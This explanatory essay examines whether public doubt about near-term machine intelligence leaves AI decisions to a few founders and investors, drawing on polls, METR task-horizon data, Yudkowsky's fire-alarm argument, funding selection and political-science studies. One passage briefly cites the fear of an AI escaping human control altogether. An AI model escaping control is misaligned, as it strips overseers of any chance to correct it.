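# Public disbelief in near-term machine intelligence and who decides the course of AI

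## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Machine intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is artificial intelligence (AI) able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Experts disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that current methods can produce it at all. Several companies are nevertheless spending very large sums to build it, and some of their leaders say they expect to succeed soon. A long-standing argument connects the public's doubts about this prospect with the question of who decides the course of AI. It runs in four steps:

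1. Most people do not expect machine intelligence soon.
2. Because they do not expect it, they do not press for a say in how companies build it.
3. Because nobody presses them, elected officials and regulators leave the matter alone.
4. The founders, funders and engineers who do expect it therefore decide among themselves.

Matt Shumer, who founded an AI company, presented the first and last steps to a very large audience in February 2026. His essay on the social network X warned that AI would reshape society much faster than most people realise, and he likened the moment to the start of the COVID pandemic, when few were paying attention. X's view counter, which is not always reliable, showed 73 million views two days later, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). Fortune's rebuttal, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), disputed his line that "the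 future is being shaped by a remarkably small number of people". It argued that Shumer himself makes whole apps from a few sentences of instruction, and that anyone could do the same. That answers only part of the complaint, because the fourth step concerns the power to decide which products get built, not the power to use them.

Each "because" in the chain can be wrong independently of the others. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, says he can picture self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate, and that his own job may go. He adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Theusch expects large changes from AI but sees no way to influence them, so if he stays silent, resignation explains it better than disbelief does. On the first step, The Stack's *How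 technology optimists seized control of the AGI narrative* makes nearly the opposite claim, that chatbot developers seem to have persuaded much of the world that human-level AI is within reach.

### Machine intelligence, AGI and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the industry's usual name for AI at human level across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary a good deal. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a report on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, describes machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a far higher bar. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of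 human labour. Someone could consistently expect the first kind of system in 2032 and the second in 2050.

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Predicting when it will arrive is separate from predicting when human-level AI will. The experts who answered Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a poll first reported in 2014, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years and a 75% chance that it would within thirty.

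A timeline is a person's estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive. "Near-term" means within about ten years of when the person states the belief, so it means by about 2028 for someone answering in 2018 and by about 2036 for someone answering in 2026.

### Why timing is a live question in 2026

The most quoted measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it would succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a job that would take a skilled programmer two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

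METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), drawing on press coverage of METR's latest update, reported that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is about twenty times o3's horizon, but this ratio is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. An earlier change, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes, left most of the re-estimated values inside their old error ranges.

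The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included work that calls for judgement, and the models did worse on it. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

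A second finding concerns how fast a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, is improving its models. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI in the work. METR called the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

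The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter stretches of real work than the METR chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. Both sets of figures could be right, since METR's headline measure relies on tasks with checkable answers and office work is messier. But they point to different timelines, and a sensible person could accept either.

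### What counts as disbelief

"Disbelief" is a loaded word because it suggests that the claim is true and that people have failed to see it. There is no settled answer to judge them against. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in early 2025 that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that it could come as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that enlarging today's language models would not get there, and Fortune (2025) judged that most academics in the field agreed with him. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, using its strict definition and assuming arrival before 2100, said 2050. A schoolteacher who also says 2050 is close to the middle of that panel, though Altman or Amodei would probably consider her a sceptic. The expert figures are also opinions. Müller and Bostrom stressed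 that they had set out to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions. "Disbelief" is therefore useful only for describing what people expect, without judging whether they are wrong.

Disbelief also covers three states of mind. One is denial, the view that machine intelligence will never come. A retired bookkeeper who sees a chatbot botch a simple sum and concludes that no machine will ever really think is in denial in this sense (the word carries no insult here). *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what American adults and Anthropic's staff expected of AI on eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Between 19% and 40% of the public, depending on the task, said that AI would never manage it, against at most 2% of the staff, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro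 il 2030*.

Distance is the view that machine intelligence will come, but much later. A nurse holds this view if she assumes that software will diagnose patients better than she does, but only in her grandchildren's time. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of this kind between the public and experts when it asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The public's median answer was 2037, and the experts' was 2030.

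Inattention is the absence of any settled view. A father with two jobs who has never thought about when machine intelligence will arrive might still name a year to be polite if a pollster calls. Surveys measure inattention poorly because people will usually name a year if the question requires one. Some people choose "I don't know" when it is offered, as 18% of the Americans in the GovAI survey did when asked whether high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad for humanity.

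These differences matter for the second step of the chain. News of a striking advance might lead the nurse to expect machine intelligence sooner but leave the bookkeeper unimpressed. The father has no belief about timing that could explain his silence.

### How to read a poll about AI

Much of the evidence comes from surveys, which vary greatly in quality. The biggest difference is how pollsters find respondents. For a random sample, they pick addresses or phone numbers by chance from a list covering nearly the whole population. For an opt-in sample, they take volunteers, often people who answer surveys for small rewards. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares the two methods using 2021 surveys. Pew gave the same questionnaire to three samples of each kind, each with about 5,000 people, and checked the answers against 28 facts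 known from official records and high-quality federal surveys. The random samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

Pew traced much of the opt-in error to "bogus" respondents, who hurry through surveys and mostly answer "Yes". In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults, and 15% of those under 30, said "Yes" to at least ten of sixteen unrelated questions; in the random samples, only 1% to 2% did. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* explains that people can enrol themselves in an opt-in panel as often as is profitable, but nobody can volunteer for a random draw. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* describes an opt-in poll that seemed to show that a substantial share of young Americans denied the Holocaust; when Pew asked a random sample, it found very few who did. Pollsters try to correct opt-in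 samples by weighting, which counts under-represented groups more heavily, but a research list from Langer Research Associates (2026) cites eight studies in which such adjustments did not consistently help.

Random samples also overrepresent people who take part in politics, because such people are more willing to join survey panels. All three of Pew's random samples overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points. A poll on AI may therefore undercount people who pay little attention to politics and exaggerate the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people when they vote, donate, protest or contact officials.

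The margin of error measures only the error due to chance in who is sampled. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about three points either way, and halving it takes four times as many people. Sacher and colleagues reported in August 2026 that 39% of American adults expected a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030, based on a sample of 10,980, and a September survey of 7,613 gave 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. The formula gives a margin of about one point for each survey, so chance alone would rarely produce a five-point rise. But the formula assumes random sampling and doesn't account for bogus answers or bad questions.

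For questions about dates, the median (the answer with half the respondents on either side) is safer than the average. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 377 members of the public answered one question about AI and subjective experience with a year. The average was 2118 and the median was 2050, because a few very late guesses raised the average by decades. The median can also mislead if analysts drop the "never" answers without saying so.

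Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. As Langer Research Associates puts it, "you get what you ask." Acquiescence is the tendency of respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* argues that it can inflate measured belief even in false claims. People will seem more expectant if asked whether they agree that AI will match human intelligence within ten years than if asked in what year, if ever, they think it will happen. If the statement is instead "AI will never match human intelligence", the same tendency will inflate measured disbelief.

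In an October 2026 poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public thinks AI will never matter much, but the figure has no time frame, so it doesn't show whether those people expect machine intelligence soon.

Finally, a survey's sponsor may have an interest in the result. Anthropic published the survey that found 39% of the public and 91% of its own staff expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and the company's value depends heavily on what people expect AI to do. Campaign groups that want stricter rules have the opposite incentive. A sponsor's interest is a reason to look up the exact question and see whether a disinterested pollster got a similar answer, but it does not make a number false. In Anthropic's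 case, an outside firm, Morning Consult, questioned the public.

### Where the views part

People disagree about the claim's premise, that most of the public thinks machine intelligence is far off. Some argue that people only seem to think so when pollsters ask in certain ways. Some say the press has made its readers complacent, while others say it has persuaded them to believe the developers' story. People also disagree about whether opinion has shifted as the systems improved, and whether expecting machine intelligence sooner makes anyone want different rules or do anything to get them. The later steps of the argument are disputed too, including how far a few founders and investors control the companies and whether lawmakers have acted when the public objected.

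## The argument that disbelief leaves the decisions to investors and developers

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, made one of the earliest versions of the argument, though he did not mean it as a complaint. He wanted a public demonstration so impressive that nobody could go on doubting the technology. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AGI Sputnik moment*, in a 2011 interview he called this an "AGI Sputnik" moment, after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch set off the space race. He hoped it would bring money into the field, including to his own project, OpenCog. He assumed that until then most of the public and most funders would not believe in the technology.

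Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, considered what such a moment would mean for regulation. They defined it as an achievement that makes useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". After that, they argued, governments could not stop the technology. Some countries might ban it, but others would see its value and continue. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the research would be moving at its fastest. Foreign governments can detect a nuclear test from far away, but they would struggle to detect a secret AI project. A ban that some countries broke might be worse than none, because it would push development towards states that cared less about ethics. Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception, that diplomats might have time to catch up if the demonstration proved misleading and research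 stalled.

Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban before the Sputnik moment was just as unlikely. On their account, even a public that fully expected machine intelligence would have had trouble getting one, because ordinary AI already made money for too many people and nobody could say where it ended and AGI began. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for this and reached no definite conclusions. Goertzel and Pitt thought it absurd to imagine the US government forcing everyone back from Google to the AltaVista of 1997 because better search was a step towards AGI.

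However, they were arguing only against a ban. A government can require companies to test their systems or publish safety plans without first defining AGI or signing a treaty. The point about secret projects has also weakened since 2012, because the most capable models now come from enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

Goertzel and Pitt worried about small groups holding the power to decide. They expressed "strong skepticism about self-appointed elite groups" and preferred to develop AGI in the open, as programmers develop Linux. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel still defends open and decentralised development as the best way to avoid disaster. He would give more people a say by releasing the code, which helps programmers more than people who can only vote.

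### The smoke-filled room and the fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that any such moment of general conviction would arrive in time. He was mainly addressing people who said AI safety work could wait until AGI was closer, but his reasoning applies to anyone waiting for a clear signal, including voters and politicians.

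He began with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They had students fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to the psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent a few minutes later and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened. They ended the test after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

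Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors told to glance at the smoke, shrug and keep writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and waved the fumes away from their faces, according to the experimenters' account quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. In a third version, students sat in groups of three without actors, and in five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke.

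The most surprising result came from the real groups. If students had behaved in groups as they did alone, all three would have stayed put about 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), and someone would have raised the alarm in about 98% of groups. Someone did in three groups out of eight, or 38%. With so few groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

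Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is uneasy but tries to look calm, sees the others looking calm, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. It has this effect even though it is not good evidence of a fire. Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, and he thought smoke under a door was a better sign of one.

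With AGI, he argued, there will be plenty of smoke but no alarm, because people can always dispute what a given advance means. He gave several reasons:

- Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible; three years later he ran the first one.
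- Progress depends on what the best-informed people know. Everyone else judges from average knowledge, so a problem can look decades from solution to most of a field while one team is finishing it.
- Researchers judge distance by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, when physicists still had to split atoms by laborious bombardment.
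- People can explain away each milestone once a machine has passed it. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, Yudkowsky thought, the main lesson was that chess needed less general intelligence than people had supposed.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that their confident talk of decades was not based on any real model of progress.

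Yudkowsky's historical cases are less decisive than they look, because he picked ones in which experts were too pessimistic. AI experts have also been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Simon's mistake, he could fairly answer, supports Yudkowsky's broader claim that nobody can predict when these things will happen. But the historical cases still don't show that an expert who says "decades" is wrong.

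His prediction about milestones has held up fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test (being mistaken for a human in conversation) and driving cars. It notes that AI has since managed them without producing general agreement that AGI is near. It also suggests a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a possible alarm, if enough people agreed beforehand on what it meant. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and the dispute about timing continued. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 probably came closest to an alarm, since it made AI a subject of ordinary conversation, but people could still disagree about how far the technology would go.

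Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI, took a more hopeful view. He proposed treating certain advances as "canaries", or early warnings of AGI. Nobody knows how much time would separate the last canary from AGI, and a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that the plan works only if there is ample time.

### Grace's reply

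Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, argued in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that real fire alarms do not work the way Yudkowsky supposed. People often ignore them. In one experiment, participants kept filling in questionnaires while the alarm rang, many of them assuming that someone would come and lead them out if it mattered. If people can ignore a ringing alarm, common knowledge cannot be the only thing that makes them leave, and the lack of an alarm for AGI matters less than Yudkowsky thought. A reader of his essay had made the related point that people leave when the alarm rings partly because schools drilled them to do so as children.

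Grace did not deny that being around others makes people less cautious. Yudkowsky's explanation, which she called the "fear shame hypothesis", was that people hide their fear because they expect others to look down on them for it. She concluded that the full explanation was broader.

FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes the experimenters' two explanations, social inhibition and diffusion of responsibility. Social inhibition includes the uncertainty people feel when those around them do nothing. Diffusion of responsibility means that each person assumes somebody else will deal with the problem. The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If social inhibition keeps people quiet, a spectacular advance that everyone sees could lead many of them to voice concerns they had kept to themselves. If people assume that the government or the experts are handling the problem, they could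 all come to expect machine intelligence within five years and still do nothing.

Someone who sides with Yudkowsky can accept most of what Grace said about alarms. Buildings have alarms because somebody paid to install them and trained people to respond, and nobody has done the equivalent for AGI. This claim is more modest than Yudkowsky's, since it implies that people could create the missing alarm.

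His argument also changes how to interpret people's silence about AGI. He suggested that anyone who feels too unsure about AGI to act should imagine that the probability is unchanged, but that everyone else shares their estimate and thinks it right to act on it. If that feels very different, he argued, their hesitation was never really about the date. A pollster would record many such people as expecting AGI to be far off, when they are held back by the fear of looking silly.

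### How disbelief selects the funders

Embarrassment might explain why most people keep quiet, but explaining why believers end up in charge requires a claim about money. When nearly all investors think a technology is fanciful, its developers have to raise money from the few who don't, and those investors can attach their own conditions.

For example, suppose that 1,000 investors have $1 million each, and that a company is trying to build machine intelligence. A share costs $1 and will pay $20 if the company succeeds within ten years, and nothing if it fails. An investor who puts the chance of success at p expects an average payout of 20 × p dollars per share, so buying makes sense only if p is above 5%.

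| Investors (invented) | Their estimate of success | Average payout on a $1 share | Do they buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1% | $0.20 | No |
| 250 | 3% | $0.60 | No |
| 40 | 10% | $2.00 | Yes |
| 10 | 40% | $8.00 | Yes |

The average estimate among all 1,000 is 2.25%, which makes the shares a bad buy. The company still raises $50 million from 50 people whose average estimate is 16%. The other 950 can decline to invest, but they cannot cancel out the money of those who do.

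Suppose that after a striking demonstration, the 250 investors who said 3% and the 40 who said 10% raise their estimates to 30%. The share price has meanwhile risen to $5, so buying makes sense for anyone whose estimate is above 5/20, or 25%. The 250 newcomers put in $1 million each, which now buys 200,000 shares instead of a million. Together they own 50 million shares, the same number as the original 50 investors, who have half the votes after supplying a sixth of the money. (The founders' own shares, left out here, would concentrate the votes further.) By the time many more people believe, the early believers have a large share of the votes that latecomers can't easily dilute.

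The company in the example would still get its first $50 million if the believers were wrong and the true chance of success were 1%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each take some step alone, and each must judge whether it is a good idea, the person who most overestimates its value is likely to take it. The step then happens more often than it should, even if everyone means well. The confidence of AI's early funders is therefore poor evidence that machine intelligence is near, because people without that confidence mostly did not invest.

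Anthropic's early history partly fits the pattern. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long paid for research into the dangers of advanced AI, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, before the company had a public product.

Disbelief has less effect on who invests once the companies have something to sell. Suppose the share in the example pays at least $2 whatever happens, because businesses buy the company's ordinary software. All 1,000 investors would then buy at $1, including the 700 who think machine intelligence is a fantasy. Disbelief can therefore explain who funded the field in its early years much better than who invests now that chatbots bring in billions of dollars. Even the early investors' advantage matters only if investing gives them votes, which depends on how each company is set up.

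### Insiders who say that too few people decide

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, made this complaint in the Financial Times. Al-Sibai reports in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* that he wrote the article after an AI researcher told him AGI might arrive at any time "from now onwards". Hogarth noted that other estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. He asked whether the researcher should warn people, and found him troubled by the responsibility but carried along by the pace of progress. Thinking of his four-year-old son, Hogarth grew angry that such decisions could be made "by a small group of private companies without democratic oversight". He considered himself part of the community he was criticising.

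According to the summary of Hogarth's interview in Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think*, political elites had so far ignored the prospect of AGI. Hogarth expected it would take a catastrophe to wake up the public and governments. Yet in June 2023, without any catastrophe, the British government chose him to chair its new AI taskforce. One appointment falls far short of democratic control, but it suggests that officials can respond sooner than he feared.

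In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen. He gave no method for the figure, which is best read as the impression of someone who knew many of them. He did not expect their position or other people's disbelief to last, because he predicted that the US government would recognize what was happening and take charge of AGI development in some form by 2027 or 2028. He later started an investment fund based on his forecast, a rough example of the selection mechanism.

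When asked on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman to make these decisions, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that no one had. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people deciding, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation. Campaigners who want to halt the race describe the situation similarly. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* refers to "a handful of massive private companies" and a society that isn't ready.

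These men are well placed to know how few people make the decisions. They also have something to gain from the claim, because a technology that might transform the world and that only a few hundred people understand sounds like a good investment. And they say more about how few people decide than about why. Hogarth blamed a race between companies that nobody oversees, and Amodei proposed regulation as the remedy. Even if the public expected AGI next year, the race or the lack of regulation might still shut it out of the decisions.

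### The Collingridge dilemma

Goertzel and Pitt's argument that a ban would fail both before and after a Sputnik moment resembles an older one about technology in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, and nobody at the time could have been expected to plan for suburbs and smog.

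Disbelief would make the early stage worse. Legislators in Collingridge's account lack information about a technology's effects but accept that the technology exists. Legislators who think machine intelligence is science fiction have no reason to look for that information.

Correction at the later stage sometimes works. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and governments eventually banned it for cars everywhere, though Algeria, the last country to stop selling it, did so only in 2021. How reassuring this is depends on the harm. Yudkowsky fears an AI that escapes human control altogether, which might leave no later stage for correcting the mistake.

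Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and investments that people can reverse cheaply if they prove harmful. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and his advice doesn't require anyone to believe in a particular date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point with an analogy that Yudkowsky borrowed. If astronomers saw aliens due to arrive in thirty years, people would start preparing now. A voter who expects machine intelligence in 2060 could reasonably want safeguards today. If many voters think like that, disbelief about timing explains much less of their silence than it must for the argument to hold.

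### Which steps evidence can test

Pollsters can find out whether most people think machine intelligence is far off, within the limits of how they word their questions. It is harder to establish whether that belief keeps people quiet. Researchers can compare what people who expect machine intelligence soon want from government with what people who expect it later want, but the two groups will also differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow the news. A better test is an experiment in which researchers show some people evidence that machine intelligence is close, show others something unrelated, and see whether the first group asks for different rules or is more willing to write to a legislator.

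Researchers could check whether officials leave AI alone because nobody presses them by looking at laws and votes, ideally in places where the public did object. Company charters and share registers show who can appoint directors or overrule them. In principle, researchers could also test whether belief in near-term machine intelligence helped determine who funded the companies early. If it did, early funders should have thought such machines much more likely at the time than the investors who declined, though few of those who declined will have left a record of their reasons.

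This kind of evidence cannot settle two parts of the argument. One is the claim that an unmistakable sign of AGI will come too late. Nobody can yet observe whether it will, and flight and fission offer only analogies. The other is the judgement that it is wrong for a few people to decide. Someone who would rather leave a difficult technology to those who understand it could accept every factual step and still not object to a few people deciding.

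## Three rival views of the public's part

According to the argument about disbelief, if most people came to expect machine intelligence within ten years, they would ask for a say, and officials would have to listen. Some critics think such a belief would strengthen the companies, because they win money and authority by talking about imminent superintelligence. Others doubt that the public's expectations matter much, since officials can often ignore what most people want. Still others expect people to act once AI does visible harm, whatever they believed about timing.

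### The argument that hype concentrates power

O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, set out the case against hype in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. He argues that a chief executive who warns that AI could destroy humanity also presents himself as one of the few people able to prevent it. If the executive's rivals are less careful, he has to build the technology before they do, which takes enormous sums, and anyone who tries to slow him down seems to be helping the rivals.

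O'Sullivan thinks the usual forecast, that AGI will arrive in five to twenty years, is convenient for the companies because it is near enough to justify investing now but far enough away to postpone any reckoning. He notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century, and the date keeps moving. Investors put in money because AGI seems close, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be taking shape there, and governments hold off on regulating to avoid handicapping domestic firms. The public hears that the subject is too technical for them and that slowing down would be irresponsible. He calls the result "learned helplessness".

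*What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) argues that promises of superintelligence can do harm whether or not the technology works. Donovan, who used to work in the White House science office, says a missed deadline would normally discredit the people who set it. But some promoters of superintelligence argue that society cannot solve problems such as climate change, so it should bet on an AI that will. A government that accepts this argument may cut spending on education or clean energy years before anyone can check the promise, and the cuts will already have done damage if superintelligence then fails to appear.

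Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) accuses policymakers of believing the companies when most researchers do not. It cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But that question was about method, so the answers don't establish the headline's claim about timing. A researcher could think that today's methods lack one important idea and still expect somebody to find it within five years.

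People who blame disbelief can accept much of O'Sullivan's argument, because it mostly concerns what investors and officials believe. If the companies persuade a few thousand of them but not the voters, a small group will decide the course of AI, just as people who blame disbelief say. The two sides disagree about what would happen if the voters were persuaded too.

O'Sullivan's examples also count against the claim that talk of superintelligence keeps regulation away. He complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its most forceful duties on the developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce to study extreme risks. The order made those developers share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. So officials who took the warnings seriously imposed duties on the companies that the warnings supposedly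 shield from regulation. O'Sullivan could answer that the duties did nothing for warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already dictates, and that they didn't last, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His examples support a narrower claim, that talk of superintelligence draws regulators' attention from present dangers to future ones.

A warning can also be true when it benefits the person who gives it. Yudkowsky and his institute were warning about superintelligence long before companies sold chatbots, and he wants the companies to stop building it. O'Sullivan traces the idea back through that institute, and grants that its abstract work helped later, more practical research by clarifying questions of control.

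His strongest point is about inevitability, which people easily confuse with nearness. Residents who hear that a dam may fail within ten years will demand repairs, but if they hear that a hurricane is coming, they can only board up their windows. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, talks about AI as if it were a hurricane. If the companies' message makes most people feel as Theusch does, then convincing more of them that machine intelligence is near could make them less likely to speak up.

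### Quiet politics

Theusch may also be right that he has no control. According to one influential view in political science, ordinary people's power over laws that affect business depends on how attentive they are.

*Quiet politics and business power* (Culpepper, 2011) examines the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs as a result, yet the rules rarely get public attention. Political parties and legislatures therefore mostly stay out of the issue, and organised managers write the rules. According to a summary of the book (*Quiet politics*, 2011), business elites in all four countries generally got the system they preferred, and the systems differed because the managers wanted different things.

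Culpepper attributes the managers' success to their skill at lobbying and to the deference of legislators, and plays down campaign donations. A legislator has reason to defer because she knows little about takeover law, the managers know a lot, and the issue won't win or lose her any votes. Politicians also worry about where companies will invest, which gives companies influence even when they don't lobby. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Pepper Culpepper* calls this "structural power" and adds that once voters become concerned about an issue, politicians turn their attention to the voters. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's own summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

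The history of American lobbying supports him. Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, took a position. American Affairs reports that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side. The issues that unite all of business are often prominent, and politicians risk losing votes if they give way to business on them.

Politics has become noisier since 2011, but Culpepper wrote in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that quiet politics still seemed "alive and well". The public can argue loudly about a subject and still ignore its details. Millions of people may argue about whether AI will take their jobs while almost nobody reads a draft rule on how developers must test their models, even though the rule may matter more.

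Those who blame disbelief can reasonably reply that Culpepper's account is compatible with theirs. He explains what business can do when the public pays little attention to an issue, and disbelief would explain why the public pays little attention to AI. But people can also ignore a development they expect. A tenant who is sure that machine intelligence will arrive by 2030 may still vote on rents, because the rent is due this month. To tell whether disbelief or more immediate concerns explain the inattention, researchers would need to know whether AI weighs more in the votes of people who expect machine intelligence sooner.

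### Gilens and Page, and their critics

A harsher view is that most people have almost no influence even on issues they care about. Its best-known support is Gilens and Page's 2014 article, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They used 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each one, Gilens and his assistants checked whether the government made the change within four years.

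They then estimated how many people favoured it at two levels of income. Those in the middle represented average citizens. Those at the 90th percentile, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, stood in for the economic elite. To measure organised pressure, the researchers compared the number of powerful interest groups on each side. Their model was, in outline:

policy change = a + b₁ × (average citizens' support) + b₂ × (affluent support) + b₃ × (interest-group support) + error

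Policy change is 1 if the government made the change and 0 if not. Each b measures how strongly the chance of a change rises with one group's support when the other two groups' support stays the same. Gilens and Page first tested each group's support alone, then all three together.

| | Average citizens | Affluent citizens | Interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
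| All three together | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have plenty of influence when their preferences are analyzed alone, but they have almost none in the full model. In that model, the chance of a policy change stays near 30% whether few or many of them want it. When support among the affluent grows from one in five to four in five, the chance rises from about 18% to 45%. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get what they want, but only because richer people happen to want it too, a situation they called "democracy by coincidence".

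If they are right, persuading the public that machine intelligence is near would achieve little. Their result is hard to reconcile with Culpepper's view, because pollsters tend to ask about fairly prominent issues, on which he would expect the public to have more influence. However, an issue can be prominent enough for pollsters to ask about without changing how anyone votes.

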